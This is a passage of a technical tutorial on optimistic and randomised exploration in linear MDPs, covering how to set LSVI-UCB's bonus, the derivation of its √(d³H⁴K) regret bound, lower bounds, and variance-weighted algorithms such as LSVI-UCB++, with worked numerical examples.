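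The backward pass then moves to step 1. With β = 1, the best Q₂ is 1.25 in both state 1 and state 2, because action b in state 2 also has features (1,0). Each of the three regression targets is therefore 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, which exceeds the true expected total of 2 because of the optimism at step 2. Λ₁ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so w₁ = (1.68, 0). In state 1, action a gets 1.68 + 0.5 = 2.18, which the cap reduces to 2. Action b gets 0 + 1 = 1, so the agent correctly starts with a.

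With β = 2, both actions reach the cap of 2 at step 1, so the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties. Some later algorithms cap Q_h at H − h + 1, the most reward the agent can collect from step h onward. This makes the estimates tighter but produces more ties. In the example, this cap is 1 at step 2, where actions a and b would also tie with β = 2.

### How large to make β

If β is too small, the agent may never try the best action. Consider a one-step problem with two actions whose feature vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. The first always gives a reward of 0.5 and the second a reward of 1. Suppose the agent starts with the first action. With β = 0 and λ = 1, it then estimates rewards of 0.25 for the first action and 0 for the second, so it repeats the first forever. The same happens for any β up to 0.5. With β = 0.6, it tries the second action after taking the first 25 times.

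If β is too large, the agent wastes episodes on actions that the data have already shown to be bad. In state 1 of the three-state problem at step 2, action b is worse than action a by 1. Once the agent has estimated the value of a accurately, it stops taking b when the bonus β/√m falls below 1, where m is the effective number of samples of b. This takes about β² samples. With c = 1, K = 1,000 and p = 0.05, the theoretical β is 13.8, so the agent tries b about 190 times, compared with about four times when β = 2.

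The theoretical bonus alone also stays at or above the cap H until m, the number of effective samples in a direction, exceeds c²d²log(2dT/p). In the example with d = 10 and H = 10, taking c = 1 and p = 0.05, this threshold is 1,750. If the agent spread its data evenly over ten perpendicular directions, it would need 17,500 episodes before any estimate fell below H, so tie-breaking would determine its actions throughout the 10,000-episode run.

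In experiments, researchers therefore use smaller bonuses. Zhang and colleagues ran LSVI-UCB with β = Hd, without the constant or the logarithm. For Cert-LSVI-UCB, a variant with a high-probability regret bound that doesn't grow with K, they multiplied the theoretical formula by 0.0004. The proofs no longer cover such settings. Tuning also takes a new set of episodes for each value tried, and the published curves don't include the regret from those episodes.

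The size of the bonus matters even in tiny problems. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) tests optimistic tabular algorithms on problems with three states and three actions, averaging over 10 runs. UCBVI with a bonus based only on the range of the values took about a million episodes before its regret began to grow more slowly than K, and so did MVP, a newer algorithm with the optimal rate. UCBVI did far better with a bonus based on the estimated variance, and a version with smaller constants had even lower regret, though of the same order.

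The right β also depends on how close the problem is to linear. If the true transitions and rewards differ from linear ones by up to ζ (in total variation distance for the transitions), Jin and colleagues use β_k = c·(d√log(2dT/p) + ζ√(kd))H in episode k, which the agent can compute only if it knows ζ. The second term grows with k because more data reduce random error but not the bias from fitting a linear function to a nonlinear one.

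### Random noise instead of a bonus

An agent can also explore by adding noise to its estimates. In Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933, the agent draws one plausible version of the problem at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) as a tractable way to do something similar with value functions, and credits Wen with introducing it in 2014.

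RLSVI replaces the bonus with Gaussian noise, which it adds to each recorded reward before the regression. It also pulls the weights towards a random vector instead of zero, and the agent then acts greedily. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) points out that the random vector is essential, because in the first episodes there are no rewards to perturb and the estimates would otherwise not be random.

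The noise gives the estimates a standard deviation proportional to the bonus. If the reward noise and each entry of the random vector have standard deviation σ, and λ = 1, then the weights at the last step are Gaussian with mean w and covariance σ²Λ⁻¹. The estimate for a pair with features φ has standard deviation σ√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). In state 1 of the worked example, the estimated advantage of a over b has mean 0.625 and standard deviation 1.12σ. The agent therefore takes b 29% of the time with σ = 1 and 39% with σ = 2, whereas with a bonus it would take the same action every time.

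Random exploration is easier to combine with neural networks than exploration bonuses are. Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues (2023) note in *Provable and Practical* that a bonus assumes fixed features, so when a network keeps changing its features, the agent has to recompute Λ from all its data each time. Their algorithm, LMC-LSVI, instead uses Langevin Monte Carlo, which is gradient descent on the ridge loss with a little Gaussian noise added at every step. After enough steps, the weights are approximately a sample from the target distribution, and the agent never has to invert a matrix.

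The theorem requires 2κ log(4HKd) steps per update, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Λ. This ratio can be of order K when the agent rarely tries some direction. In practice Ishfaq and colleagues used far fewer steps. With four steps per update, a neural-network version kept a high return on chains of up to 100 states with a large reward at the far end, while the performance of other deep exploration methods fell quickly as the chains got longer. With one step per update, it was competitive with seven other methods on eight hard Atari games and had a clear advantage in two of them. The theorem for linear MDPs doesn't cover these networks.

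The guarantee for LMC-LSVI is also weaker than LSVI-UCB's. It holds only for failure probabilities above about 12%, because a single random draw is optimistic only with constant probability. Ishfaq and colleagues fix this by drawing M weight vectors and using the largest of the M estimates. Their formula gives M ≈ 113 for H = 10, K = 10,000 and a failure probability of 5%.

The best known regret rates for randomised methods are worse than those for bonus-based methods. *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2019) introduced OPT-RLSVI, an optimistic variant of RLSVI. LSVI-PHE (2021) perturbs past rewards with fresh noise. *More Efficient Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Sampling* (2024) gave a bound on expected regret that improves the dependence on d but includes an extra term for sampling error.

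| Method | How it explores | Regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-RLSVI | Gaussian noise | √(d⁴H⁵K) |
| LSVI-UCB | bonus | √(d³H⁴K) |
| LSVI-PHE | noise on past rewards | √(d³H⁴K) |
| LMC-LSVI | Langevin noise | √(d³H⁴K) |
| Approximate sampling (2024) | sampled value functions | √(d²H⁴K), in expectation |
| LSVI-UCB++ | bonus based on variance | √(d²H³K) |

LSVI-UCB++ is the 2023 algorithm of He and coauthors.

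### Updating only when the data have changed enough

LSVI-UCB recomputes its estimates before every episode, even though one more episode hardly changes them after thousands. LSVI-UCB++ recomputes them only when, at some step of the episode, the determinant of the data matrix has at least doubled since the last update. The determinant measures how much the agent has learned in all directions together. In the worked example, it starts at 1 at both steps and is 2, 3 and 4 after the three episodes, so the agent would update only after episodes 1 and 3.

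This rule makes updates rare. With λ = 1, the determinant at one step is at most (1 + K/d)^d after K episodes, so it can double at most d·log₂(1 + K/d) times. Over H steps there are at most dH·log₂(1 + K/d) updates, or about 1,000 in 10,000 episodes when d = H = 10. Until the determinant doubles, the uncertainty computed from the old matrix is at most √2 times the uncertainty from the current one, so delaying the update does little harm.

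Rare updates save computing time and help when changing the policy is difficult. He et al. also rely on them to prove the optimal rate. *Towards Optimal Differentially Private Regret Bounds in Linear MDPs* (Sahu, 2025) uses them for privacy. Its algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the regression sums and matrices so that one user's data barely affect other users' actions, and it needs less noise when there are fewer updates.

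### Experiments on linear MDPs

Most papers on linear MDPs contain only theorems, and the few experiments use small artificial problems. Zhang and colleagues ran some of the most recent ones in 2026. They generated random linear MDPs in the mixture form, with features and next-state distributions drawn from the simplex, in four sizes:

| States | Actions | H | d | d³H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 108 |
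| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 675 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 51,200 |

The last column gives the number of episodes after which the LSVI-UCB bound, √(d³H⁴K), falls below HK, ignoring constants and logarithms. With fewer episodes, the bound is no better than the regret of an agent that never learns. The learner knew the rewards, which were random and not linear in the features, and had to learn only the transitions. Each algorithm played 20,000 episodes on ten random problems of each size, and the simulation computed regret exactly.

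LSVI-UCB++ had lower regret than LSVI-UCB and Cert-LSVI-UCB at all four problem sizes. Towards the end, its regret divided by log K was nearly constant, so the regret was growing roughly logarithmically. Zhang and colleagues proved that this must eventually happen when the best action in every state beats the others by at least some gap Δ. Their bound on expected regret is of order d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵, up to logarithmic factors. For the largest problem, d⁶H⁵ alone is about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, while regret over the whole run cannot exceed 200,000, so the logarithmic growth began long before the theorem guarantees it.

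A second set of problems had 10 states, 10 actions, H = 10 and a gap set between 0.2 and 0.8. Only the first action mattered, because it determined the probability of reaching a group of states that gave a reward of 1 at every later step. The best action reached these states about 60% of the time, and a gap of 0.2 corresponded to a difference of only 2.2 percentage points in that probability. LSVI-UCB++ again had the lowest regret, and later in the run its regret was smaller for larger gaps. Since the ten actions had only three distinct feature vectors, the problem was in effect a bandit with three options.

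The bonus settings probably account for part of the advantage of LSVI-UCB++. LSVI-UCB ran with β = Hd (80 in the largest problem), the full order its theory requires. The theory for LSVI-UCB++ requires a multiplier of order √d in the optimistic estimate and d^(3/2)H in a second, pessimistic estimate that the algorithm uses to calculate variance. Zhang and colleagues set both to √d, so the pessimistic multiplier was smaller than its theoretical order by a factor of dH. They did not report results for LSVI-UCB with a similarly reduced bonus.

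Sahu's simulation gave the same ranking. It used a synthetic linear MDP from earlier papers, with H = 20 and results averaged over 10 runs. LSVI-UCB++ had lower regret than LSVI-UCB, and so did its private version, despite the added noise. As Sahu relaxed the privacy requirement, the private version approached the ordinary one. He concludes that privacy adds almost no regret, but his bound doesn't support his claim that this matches the theory because the added regret appears in lower-order terms. The bound is d√(H³K) plus a privacy term of order H^(15/4)d^(7/6)√K/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Both terms grow like √K, and at H = 20 the privacy term is more than 800/ε times the other, so the bound allows privacy to add far more regret than it did in the simulation.

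Randomised exploration can perform as well as a bonus in practice. Ishfaq and colleagues tested LMC-LSVI on RiverSwim with 12 states and H = 40. It did about as well as LSVI-UCB and better than LSVI-PHE, OPT-RLSVI and OPPO, an optimistic method that improves its policy gradually. The comparison used the best runs of each method after tuning.

Lee and Oh also tuned every method when they compared their hierarchical algorithm with LSVI-UCB and others on a version of RiverSwim with repeated blocks of states. The agent earns 0.005 for staying at the left end and 1 for reaching the right end and continuing to swim. The three versions had 8, 14 and 20 states, with H = 15, 22 and 29. The features were tabular, so d was 16, 28 and 40. Each run lasted 200 episodes. Even in the smallest version, d³H² is about 920,000, so the LSVI-UCB regret bound is vacuous over 200 episodes and the comparison doesn't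 test it.

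## Deriving the regret bound

With λ = 1 and the theoretical β, LSVI-UCB has regret of order √(d³H⁴K), up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − p. Jin and colleagues proved this bound, writing it as √(d³H³T).

The proof shows that the agent's value estimates are never too low, and that each exceeds the value implied by the next step's estimates by at most twice the exploration bonus. Regret is therefore at most about twice the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path. This sum grows like √K because each visit shrinks the bonus for similar features.

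Below, w_h^k and Q_h^k are the weights and Q-value estimates that LSVI-UCB computes at the start of episode k, and V_h^k(s) = max_a Q_h^k(s,a). The uncertainty of a state-action pair is √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ), so its bonus is β times this uncertainty.

### Estimating an average instead of a model

At step h the regression has to estimate r_h(s,a) + E[V(s′)], where V is the value function the agent has just computed for step h + 1. The reward is easy, because it is linear and the agent observes it directly. For the average E[V(s′)], ridge regression returns a weighted sum over the recorded next states:

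Σ_τ c_τ V(s′_τ), with c_τ = φ(s,a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ_τ.

We can read the weights c_τ as an estimated transition distribution that puts c_τ on the state s′_τ. In the three-state problem after three episodes, each weight for action a in state 1 at step 1 is ¼. The agent stayed in state 1 twice and moved to state 2 once, so the estimated distribution is (0.5, 0.25, 0), while the true one is (0.8, 0.2, 0). The estimate sums to 0.75 rather than 1 because of the ridge penalty.

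If the state space is continuous, this estimate puts all its weight on at most k − 1 points, so it never comes close to a smooth distribution. But the proof only requires the weighted sum of V to be close to its true average for the functions V the algorithm uses.

To measure the difference, replace each recorded V(s′_τ) with its expected value given the state and action at that time. In a linear MDP this expected value is φ_τᵀw(V), where w(V) = ∫V dμ_h, so the weighted sum becomes

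φᵀΛ_h⁻¹(Σ φ_τφ_τᵀ)w(V) = φᵀw(V) − λφᵀΛ_h⁻¹w(V).

The term φᵀw(V) is exactly E[V(s′)]. This step uses the linearity of the transitions, which lets the agent use experience from one part of the state space to learn about a state-action pair it has never been near. The other term, the bias from the ridge penalty, is at most √λ·‖w(V)‖ times the uncertainty. Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Exploration with linear function approximation*, assumes the stronger normalisation of μ_h, which gives ‖w(V)‖ ≤ H√d. With λ = 1, the bias is then at most H√d times the uncertainty.

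What remains is noise: the weighted sum of the differences between V(s′_τ) and its expected value.

### Why ordinary concentration fails

Suppose someone had fixed V before the agent collected any data. Each difference would then have mean zero given the past and size at most H. The confidence bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and coauthors for linear bandits would apply, with the noise scaled up by H. Jamieson, in *Linear MDPs and Online RL*, states it in this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the noise is at most

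H√(d log(1 + k/(λd)) + 2 log(1/δ))

times the uncertainty. A β of order H√d would then be enough.

But V_{h+1}^k depends on the data, because the agent computes it from steps h + 1 onwards in the same episodes, and those steps start from the next states s′_τ. For example, the bonus in V_{h+1}^k is smaller at states whose features the agent has often seen.

This kind of dependence can make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose the next state is uniformly distributed over a million states and the agent has recorded 100 of them. Let V be H on the recorded states and 0 everywhere else. Its average over the data is H, but its true average is at most H/10,000. If V could be any function of the data, we could not guarantee that the two averages are close.

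LSVI-UCB can't produce such a function, because every V it computes has the form

V(s) = min{max_a [φ(s,a)ᵀw + √(φ(s,a)ᵀAφ(s,a))], H}, with A = β²Λ⁻¹.

A vector w of d numbers and a d × d matrix A determine the whole function, no matter how many states there are. Jin and colleagues therefore prove the noise bound for all functions of this form at once, so it holds for whichever one results from the data. This is called uniform concentration.

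### Covering the value functions

Infinitely many functions have this form, but many are nearly identical. An ε-cover is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of some function on the list, at every state. The covering number N is the length of the shortest such list.

The length of the list, N, matters because the proof takes a union bound over the functions on it. If the noise bound fails with probability at most δ′ for each function, the probability that it fails for at least one of them is at most Nδ′. To keep this at or below δ, the proof sets δ′ = δ/N, which replaces log(1/δ) in the noise bound with log N + log(1/δ). The noise bound therefore depends on the length of the list only through log N.

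To bound N, Jin and colleagues compare two functions in the class with parameters (w, A) and (w′, A′). Their values differ by at most ‖w − w′‖ + √‖A − A′‖ at every state, since neither taking the maximum over actions nor capping at H can increase a difference. It is therefore enough to cover the possible vectors and the possible matrices. Covering a ball of radius R in n dimensions to within ε takes at most (1 + 2R/ε)ⁿ points. The vector has n = d and the matrix has n = d², and the result is

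log N ≤ d log(1 + 4L/ε) + d² log(1 + 8√d·β²/(λε²)),

where L = 2H√(dK/λ) bounds the length of w.

Suppose d = H = 10, K = 10,000, p = 0.05, λ = 1, and c = 1 in β. With ε = dH/K = 0.01, the bound on log N is about 2,600, of which about 2,450 comes from the matrix. The list may have more than 10^1,100 functions, but the noise bound depends only on the square root of 2,600, about 51. Replacing V with the nearest function on the list adds an error of order dH times the uncertainty, which is no larger than the noise bound.

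Since log N is of order d², the noise is at most of order H·√(d²) = dH times the uncertainty. This is why β is of order dH in LSVI-UCB, instead of H√d. Krishnamurthy attributes the extra √d to a union bound over roughly exp(d²) possible value functions. This extra factor comes entirely from the matrix in the bonus. If the vector w were the value functions' only parameter, log N would be of order d, and β would be of order H√d.

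The choice of β is slightly circular, because β has to exceed a noise bound that itself contains β. But β appears in that bound only inside a logarithm, so some constant c is large enough. Jin and colleagues don't calculate c. In the example, their inequalities give c ≈ 3 and β ≈ 1,250, although no value in the problem exceeds 10. The bonus for a pair falls below 10 only after about 16,000 effective samples in its direction.

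### The error at one step

The noise and the ridge bias together are at most β times the uncertainty. With probability at least 1 − p/2, the following therefore holds for all episodes, steps, states and actions at once:

φ(s,a)ᵀw_h^k = r_h(s,a) + E[V_{h+1}^k(s′)] + Δ, with |Δ| ≤ β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ(s,a)).

Jin and colleagues prove this as Lemma B.4, in a version that subtracts the true value Q_h^π of an arbitrary policy from both sides. The right-hand side contains the agent's own estimate for the next step, V_{h+1}^k, not the true optimal value. The regression is therefore accurate relative to that estimate, which may itself be too high.

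In the three-state problem, β = 1 is too small for the lemma. For action a in state 1, the regression at step 1 returned 1.68 instead of 2.25, an error larger than the bonus of 0.5. The optimistic estimate was still above the true optimal value of 2, but only because the estimates at step 2 were 0.25 too high. The proof needs a β large enough for the bonus to cover the regression error.

### Why copying a bandit algorithm fails

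Comparing the lemma with a bandit analysis suggests why a naive copy of a bandit algorithm has regret exponential in H, though Jin and colleagues don't explain this.

Suppose the learner knows only that Q*_h is linear at each step, and treats step h as a linear bandit with r + V_{h+1}(s′) as the reward. V_{h+1} has errors of size up to e. The bandit analysis uses only the size of these errors, and regression can magnify arbitrary errors. For example, if the learner has one observation along each of the d coordinate axes, each too high by e, least squares overestimates the value in the direction (1, …, 1)/√d by √d·e.

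If the error at each step is √d times the error at the next step, plus b, then the error grows geometrically from the last step back to the first. With d = 4 and H = 10, it can reach 1,023b at the first step.

In a linear MDP, errors add instead. The error at step h + 1 enters step h as the average of V_{h+1}^k − V*_{h+1} over the next state, which is never larger than the largest error. The same ten steps therefore give an error of at most 10b. The example with the coordinate axes can't occur, because all the features in a linear MDP lie on one hyperplane that misses the origin, and the hyperplane through the ends of the axis vectors does not contain (1, …, 1)/√d.

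A learner could also copy a bandit algorithm by treating each plan for a whole episode as one option. With A actions at each of H steps, there are at least A^H plans. Their values share no weight vector, because the weights w_1^π depend on what the policy does later, so the learner would have to try the plans more or less one by one.

### Optimism by backward induction

The lemma implies that Q_h^k(s,a) ≥ Q*_h(s,a) everywhere (Lemma B.5 in Jin and colleagues). After the last step both sides are zero. Now suppose that V_{h+1}^k ≥ V*_{h+1} in every state. Then

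φᵀw_h^k + bonus ≥ r_h(s,a) + E[V_{h+1}^k(s′)] ≥ r_h(s,a) + E[V*_{h+1}(s′)] = Q*_h(s,a).

The first inequality holds because the bonus is at least as large as |Δ|, and the second follows from the assumption about step h + 1. Capping the estimate at H keeps it at least as large as Q*, because Q* never exceeds H. Taking the maximum over actions gives V_h^k ≥ V*_h, and the same argument then applies to step h − 1.

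The rest of the proof depends on optimism, which ensures that V*_1 is at most V_1^k. The proof can therefore replace the unknown optimal value with the agent's own estimate, so the regret depends only on errors at the states and actions the agent visits, where it gathers data. Without optimism, the regret would also depend on how badly the agent underestimates the value of states that an optimal policy visits, where it may have no data.

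### From regret to a sum of bonuses

At each step the agent takes the action with the largest Q_h^k, so V_h^k(s_h) is its estimate for the action it actually takes. By the lemma, this estimate exceeds r_h + E[V_{h+1}^k] by at most twice the bonus: one bonus for the regression error, and one for the bonus that the algorithm adds. The true value of the agent's policy π_k is exactly r_h + E[V_{h+1}^{π_k}]. Let G_h = V_h^k(s_h) − V_h^{π_k}(s_h) be the gap between the agent's estimate and what its policy is really worth. Subtracting gives

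G_h ≤ E[G_{h+1}] + 2β·u_h,

where u_h is the uncertainty of the pair the agent chose at step h. Unrolling this from step 1 to step H shows that G_1 is at most 2β times the expected sum of the uncertainties along the path. Because of optimism, the regret in the episode is at most G_1.

The recursion contains the expected gap at the next state, but the data contain only the state the agent actually reached. The difference between the two has mean zero given everything before it, and its size is at most 2H. A sequence of such differences is called a martingale difference sequence, and its sum typically grows like the square root of the number of terms. Over KH steps it is of order H√(KH) = √(H³K), with probability at least 1 − p/2. Therefore

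Regret(K) ≤ 2β Σ_k Σ_h u_h^k + Õ(√(H³K)).

The martingale term is smaller than the sum of bonuses by a factor of √(d³H), which is 100 when d = H = 10.

### The elliptical potential lemma

It remains to bound the sum of the uncertainties at a single step h over K episodes. The tool is the same bound on squared uncertainties as in the linear bandit. It is called the elliptical potential lemma, and Jamieson credits it to the 2011 paper of Abbasi-Yadkori and coauthors. Its proof tracks the determinant of the data matrix Λ_h. Adding φφᵀ to Λ multiplies the determinant by 1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, so a visit with uncertainty u multiplies it by 1 + u². After K episodes, starting from λ = 1,

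det Λ = (1 + u_1²)(1 + u_2²)…(1 + u_K²).

Since λ = 1 and ‖φ‖ ≤ 1, each u_k is at most 1, so u_k² ≤ 2 log(1 + u_k²). Summing over the episodes gives Σ u_k² ≤ 2 log det Λ.

The determinant can't grow very fast. It is the product of the d eigenvalues of Λ, whose sum is at most d + K. For a given sum the product is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so det Λ ≤ (1 + K/d)^d and

Σ u_k² ≤ 2d log(1 + K/d).

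In the three-state problem, the agent chose a state-action pair with features (1,0) at step 1 in all three episodes. The squared uncertainties were 1, ½ and ⅓, which sum to 1.83. The determinant of Λ reached 4, so the bound 2 log det Λ is 2.77. The bound 2d log(1 + K/d) is 3.67.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties themselves sum to at most √(2dK log(1 + K/d)). For d = 10 and K = 10,000 this is about 1,175, compared with 10,000 if the uncertainty never fell below 1. The √(dK) rate is the right one. For example, an agent that spread its visits evenly over ten perpendicular directions would still have uncertainties summing to about 620. In the tabular case, where u is about 1/√n after n visits and d = SA, the bound becomes the √(SAK) of tabular proofs.

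The lemma applies to any sequence of features, which is important because the agent's policy changes between episodes and the starting states may be arbitrary.

### Multiplying the factors

The sum of uncertainties is of order √(dK) at each step, and there are H steps. Multiplying by 2β, which is of order dH, gives

dH · H · √(dK) = √(d³H⁴K).

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| H | Values range up to H, which sets the size of the noise in the regression targets |
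| √d | Regression in d dimensions, as in the linear bandit |
| √d | Uniform concentration over the possible bonus matrices |
| H | Adding up the bonuses over the H steps of an episode |
| √(dK) | The elliptical potential lemma, applied to one step over K episodes |

The first three factors make up β. A linear bandit has no next step, so both factors of H and the √d for uniform concentration disappear, leaving d√K.

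For a tabular problem with d = SA, the bound is √((SA)³H⁴K), which is SA√H times the best tabular rate. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, this factor exceeds 3,000. The analysis of LSVI-UCB is therefore loose, and He et al. have since improved the rate to d√(H³K) for large K by changing the algorithm.

### From regret to samples

If every episode starts in the same state, the usual conversion from regret gives a sample complexity of d³H⁴/ε² episodes, up to constants and logarithms. If the starting state is instead drawn from a fixed distribution, adding one step to the start of each episode reduces the problem to this case, as Jin and colleagues noted in their 2018 paper on Q-learning.

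To raise the probability of success, the agent can repeat the run a few times and test each resulting policy. Estimating a policy's value to within about ε takes on the order of H²/ε² episodes, which is negligible next to the d³H⁴/ε² episodes of a run.

The 2019 paper gives a bound of d³H³/ε² episodes, or d³H⁴/ε² samples, where a sample is one step. The number of episodes is too small by a factor of H, most likely because the paper treats the correct number of episodes, d³H⁴/ε², as a number of steps and then divides by H. The 2020 conference version and the later journal version both give the regret bound as √(d³H³T), which also implies d³H⁴/ε² episodes.

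With d = H = 10 and ε = 1, the formula gives 10⁷ episodes, or 10⁸ steps. Since the total reward in an episode is at most 10, the resulting policy may still fall short of the best one by a tenth of the maximum. The formula also leaves out large constants and logarithms. With c = 3 and p = 0.05, the proof guarantees an average shortfall of 1 only after about 6 × 10¹¹ episodes. The extra factor of roughly 60,000 is the product of 9 from c², 8 from the other constants in the proof, about 35 from the logarithm in β², and about 25 from the elliptical potential lemma.

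These are upper bounds, and the experiments on small random problems suggest that LSVI-UCB learns much faster. The bounds are still useful for comparing algorithms. The best tabular guarantee is SAH³/ε² episodes, so the linear guarantee is smaller only if SA exceeds d³H, which is 10,000 state-action pairs in this example. Later algorithms need fewer episodes in theory. For example, *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) gives a computationally efficient method whose sample complexity for finding an ε-optimal policy has the best possible dependence on d.

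## Reaching the best possible rate

LSVI-UCB has regret of order √(d³H⁴K). In 2021 Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári proved that every algorithm has regret of at least order d√(H³K) on some linear MDP. This lower bound is smaller by a factor of √(dH). Newer algorithms have closed the gap, but their guarantees hold only when the number of episodes K is enormous.

### A problem on which every algorithm does badly

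The following problem, condensed from a construction by Zhou and coauthors, forces regret of this order. It has two states, waiting and rewarding, and every episode starts in the waiting state. An action is a list of d − 2 signs, each +1 or −1, so there are 2^(d−2) actions. At step h, action a moves the agent from the waiting state to the rewarding state with probability 1/H + ⟨μ_h, a⟩ and otherwise leaves it waiting. The entries of μ_h all have the same small magnitude q, but the agent doesn't know their signs. Once in the rewarding state, the agent earns 1 at every step until the episode ends.

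This is a linear MDP with d features. The feature vector is (1, a, 0) in the waiting state and (0, …, 0, 1) in the rewarding state, scaled to length at most 1.

The best action at step h matches every sign of μ_h, and each wrong sign lowers the chance of moving by 2q. Moving during the first half of the episode is worth an amount of order H, because the agent then collects a reward at every remaining step. An agent that stays has only about a 1/H chance of moving at each later step.

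To learn one sign, the agent has to distinguish two probabilities near 1/H that differ by 2q. It can't make the test easier by choosing clever actions, because each sign shifts the probability by q whatever the others are. After K episodes, the observed frequency of moving has a standard deviation of about 1/√(HK). If q is about that size, the agent still gets a fixed fraction of the signs wrong at every step. In each episode it makes of order d mistakes at each of order H steps, and each mistake costs about qH. Over K episodes the regret is of order

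K · H · d · (1/√(HK)) · H = d√(H³K).

The argument requires K to be at least about d²H, since otherwise the q's could add up to more than 1/H, which would make some probabilities negative.

### A simulator doesn't help

By the usual conversion, regret of d√(H³K) corresponds to d²H³/ε² episodes. The d² is needed even when the learner doesn't have to explore. Weisz, György and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs*. On some exact linear MDPs, a planner that can query a simulator at any state and action needs at least order d²/((1−γ)³α²) queries to find a policy within α of optimal. With H = 1/(1−γ), this is d²H³/α².

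A query is a single step, not an episode, so the episodic count of d²H³/ε² episodes, or d²H⁴/ε² steps, looks larger by a factor of H. The factor appears because transitions in the episodic setting can differ at each of the H steps, so there is H times as much to learn, whereas in the setting of Weisz and coauthors they never change.

Yang and Wang's simulator method needs a number of samples proportional to d instead of d², but only if every other pair is a weighted average of a small set of anchor pairs. The two-state problem has no such set, because its actions are the corners of a cube and no corner is a weighted average of other corners. All 2^(d−2) actions would have to be anchors.

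### Why the tabular rate is still better

With d = SA, the rate d√(H³K) becomes SA√(H³K), which is √(SA) times the tabular rate of √(SAH³K). For 100 states and 10 actions, this factor is about 32. The analysis of LSVI-UCB gives a factor of more than 3,000 in the same case. Most of that loss was therefore avoidable, but no guarantee that depends only on d, H and K can remove the remaining factor of 32.

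The lower bound applies to the hardest linear MDP with d features, and tabular problems are easier. In the two-state problem, every observation mixes d unknown numbers, and the agent has to choose among exponentially many combinations of them, so some combination will look much better than it is. The regression error in one fixed direction is typically about one standard deviation, but the largest error over all directions is about √d standard deviations, so β must be of order √d even in a linear bandit. In a tabular problem, only SA directions matter, and each has its own coordinate. A multiplier of order √log(SA) is therefore enough, and an algorithm that uses √d explores more than it needs to.

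The tabular rate can also be larger than the linear one. Written as a table, the two-state problem with d = 10 has 512 state-action pairs, so the tabular rate has a factor of √512, or about 23, where the linear rate has d = 10. This gap grows exponentially with d.

### Where LSVI-UCB loses √(dH)

Hu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, trace the excess regret to two features of the analysis. The bonus is set as if the noise in every regression target were as large as the target's range, H, which adds a factor of √H. The covering argument adds a factor of √d.

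ELEANOR, an algorithm that Zanette and coauthors published in 2020, avoids the second loss without a bonus. Its regret is d√(H⁴K), which has the right power of d. Agarwal, Jin and Zhang explain in *VOQL* (2022) that ELEANOR is impractical to run because it solves a constrained optimisation problem that enforces optimism only in the starting state. The first efficient algorithms with the optimal rate kept the bonus but changed what it measures.

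### Weighting observations by their variance

The total reward in an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most of order H². For a fixed policy with known rewards, this variance is also the sum, over the H steps, of the expected variance of the next state's value. A single step can therefore have a variance of order H², but the average over the steps is at most of order H. The analysis of LSVI-UCB allows for H² at every step. The two-state problem reaches the average of order H, because at each step the agent has about a 1/H chance of a move worth about H, which gives a variance of about (1/H) · H² = H.

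LSVI-UCB++, the algorithm of He and colleagues, exploits this through weighted ridge regression. It divides each squared error by an estimate σ̄² of that observation's variance, so an observation with a standard deviation of 10 counts a hundredth as much as one with a standard deviation of 1. The data matrix becomes

Λ_h = λI + Σ φ_τφ_τᵀ/σ̄_τ², with λ = 1/H²,

and the bonus is β√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) with β of order √d.

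The agent can estimate the variance by linear regression even though the variance isn't linear in the features. It equals E[V²] − (E[V])², and both expectations are linear because the transitions are. In the three-state problem, the optimal values at step 2 are 1, 1 and 0.5:

| Features | E[V] | E[V²] | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
| (½, ½) | 0.875 | 0.8125 | 0.0469 |

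The last row is the average of the other two in the E[V] and E[V²] columns, but not in the variance column. LSVI-UCB++ therefore runs one regression with the next state's value as its target and another with the squared value.

The improved power of H follows from the elliptical potential lemma. Write u for the uncertainty √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) of the chosen pair. The lemma applies to the scaled features φ/σ̄, so the squares of u/σ̄ sum to about d at each step and dH over all steps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

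Σ u = Σ σ̄ · (u/σ̄) ≤ √(Σ σ̄²) · √(dH).

If the variances sum to H²K, the right-hand side is √(dH³K). Multiplying by β = √d gives d√(H³K).

### Splitting the value function

The argument above assumed that β = √d is large enough, but covering all the value functions the algorithm might produce would require a larger multiplier. He and colleagues avoid this with an idea from the tabular analysis of UCBVI. They split the estimated value V_k of the next state into two parts:

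V_k = V* + (V_k − V*).

V* is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the data. The ordinary confidence bound therefore applies to its noise without a covering argument, and the multiplier is of order √d.

The other part, V_k − V*, depends on the data, so bounding its noise still requires the covering argument. In LSVI-UCB++ the logarithm of the covering number is about d³H, which multiplies the variance in the noise bound. But V_k − V* shrinks as the agent learns, and so does its variance. If that variance is at most σ̄²/(d³H), the d³H factor cancels and this part adds no more to the noise bound than V* does.

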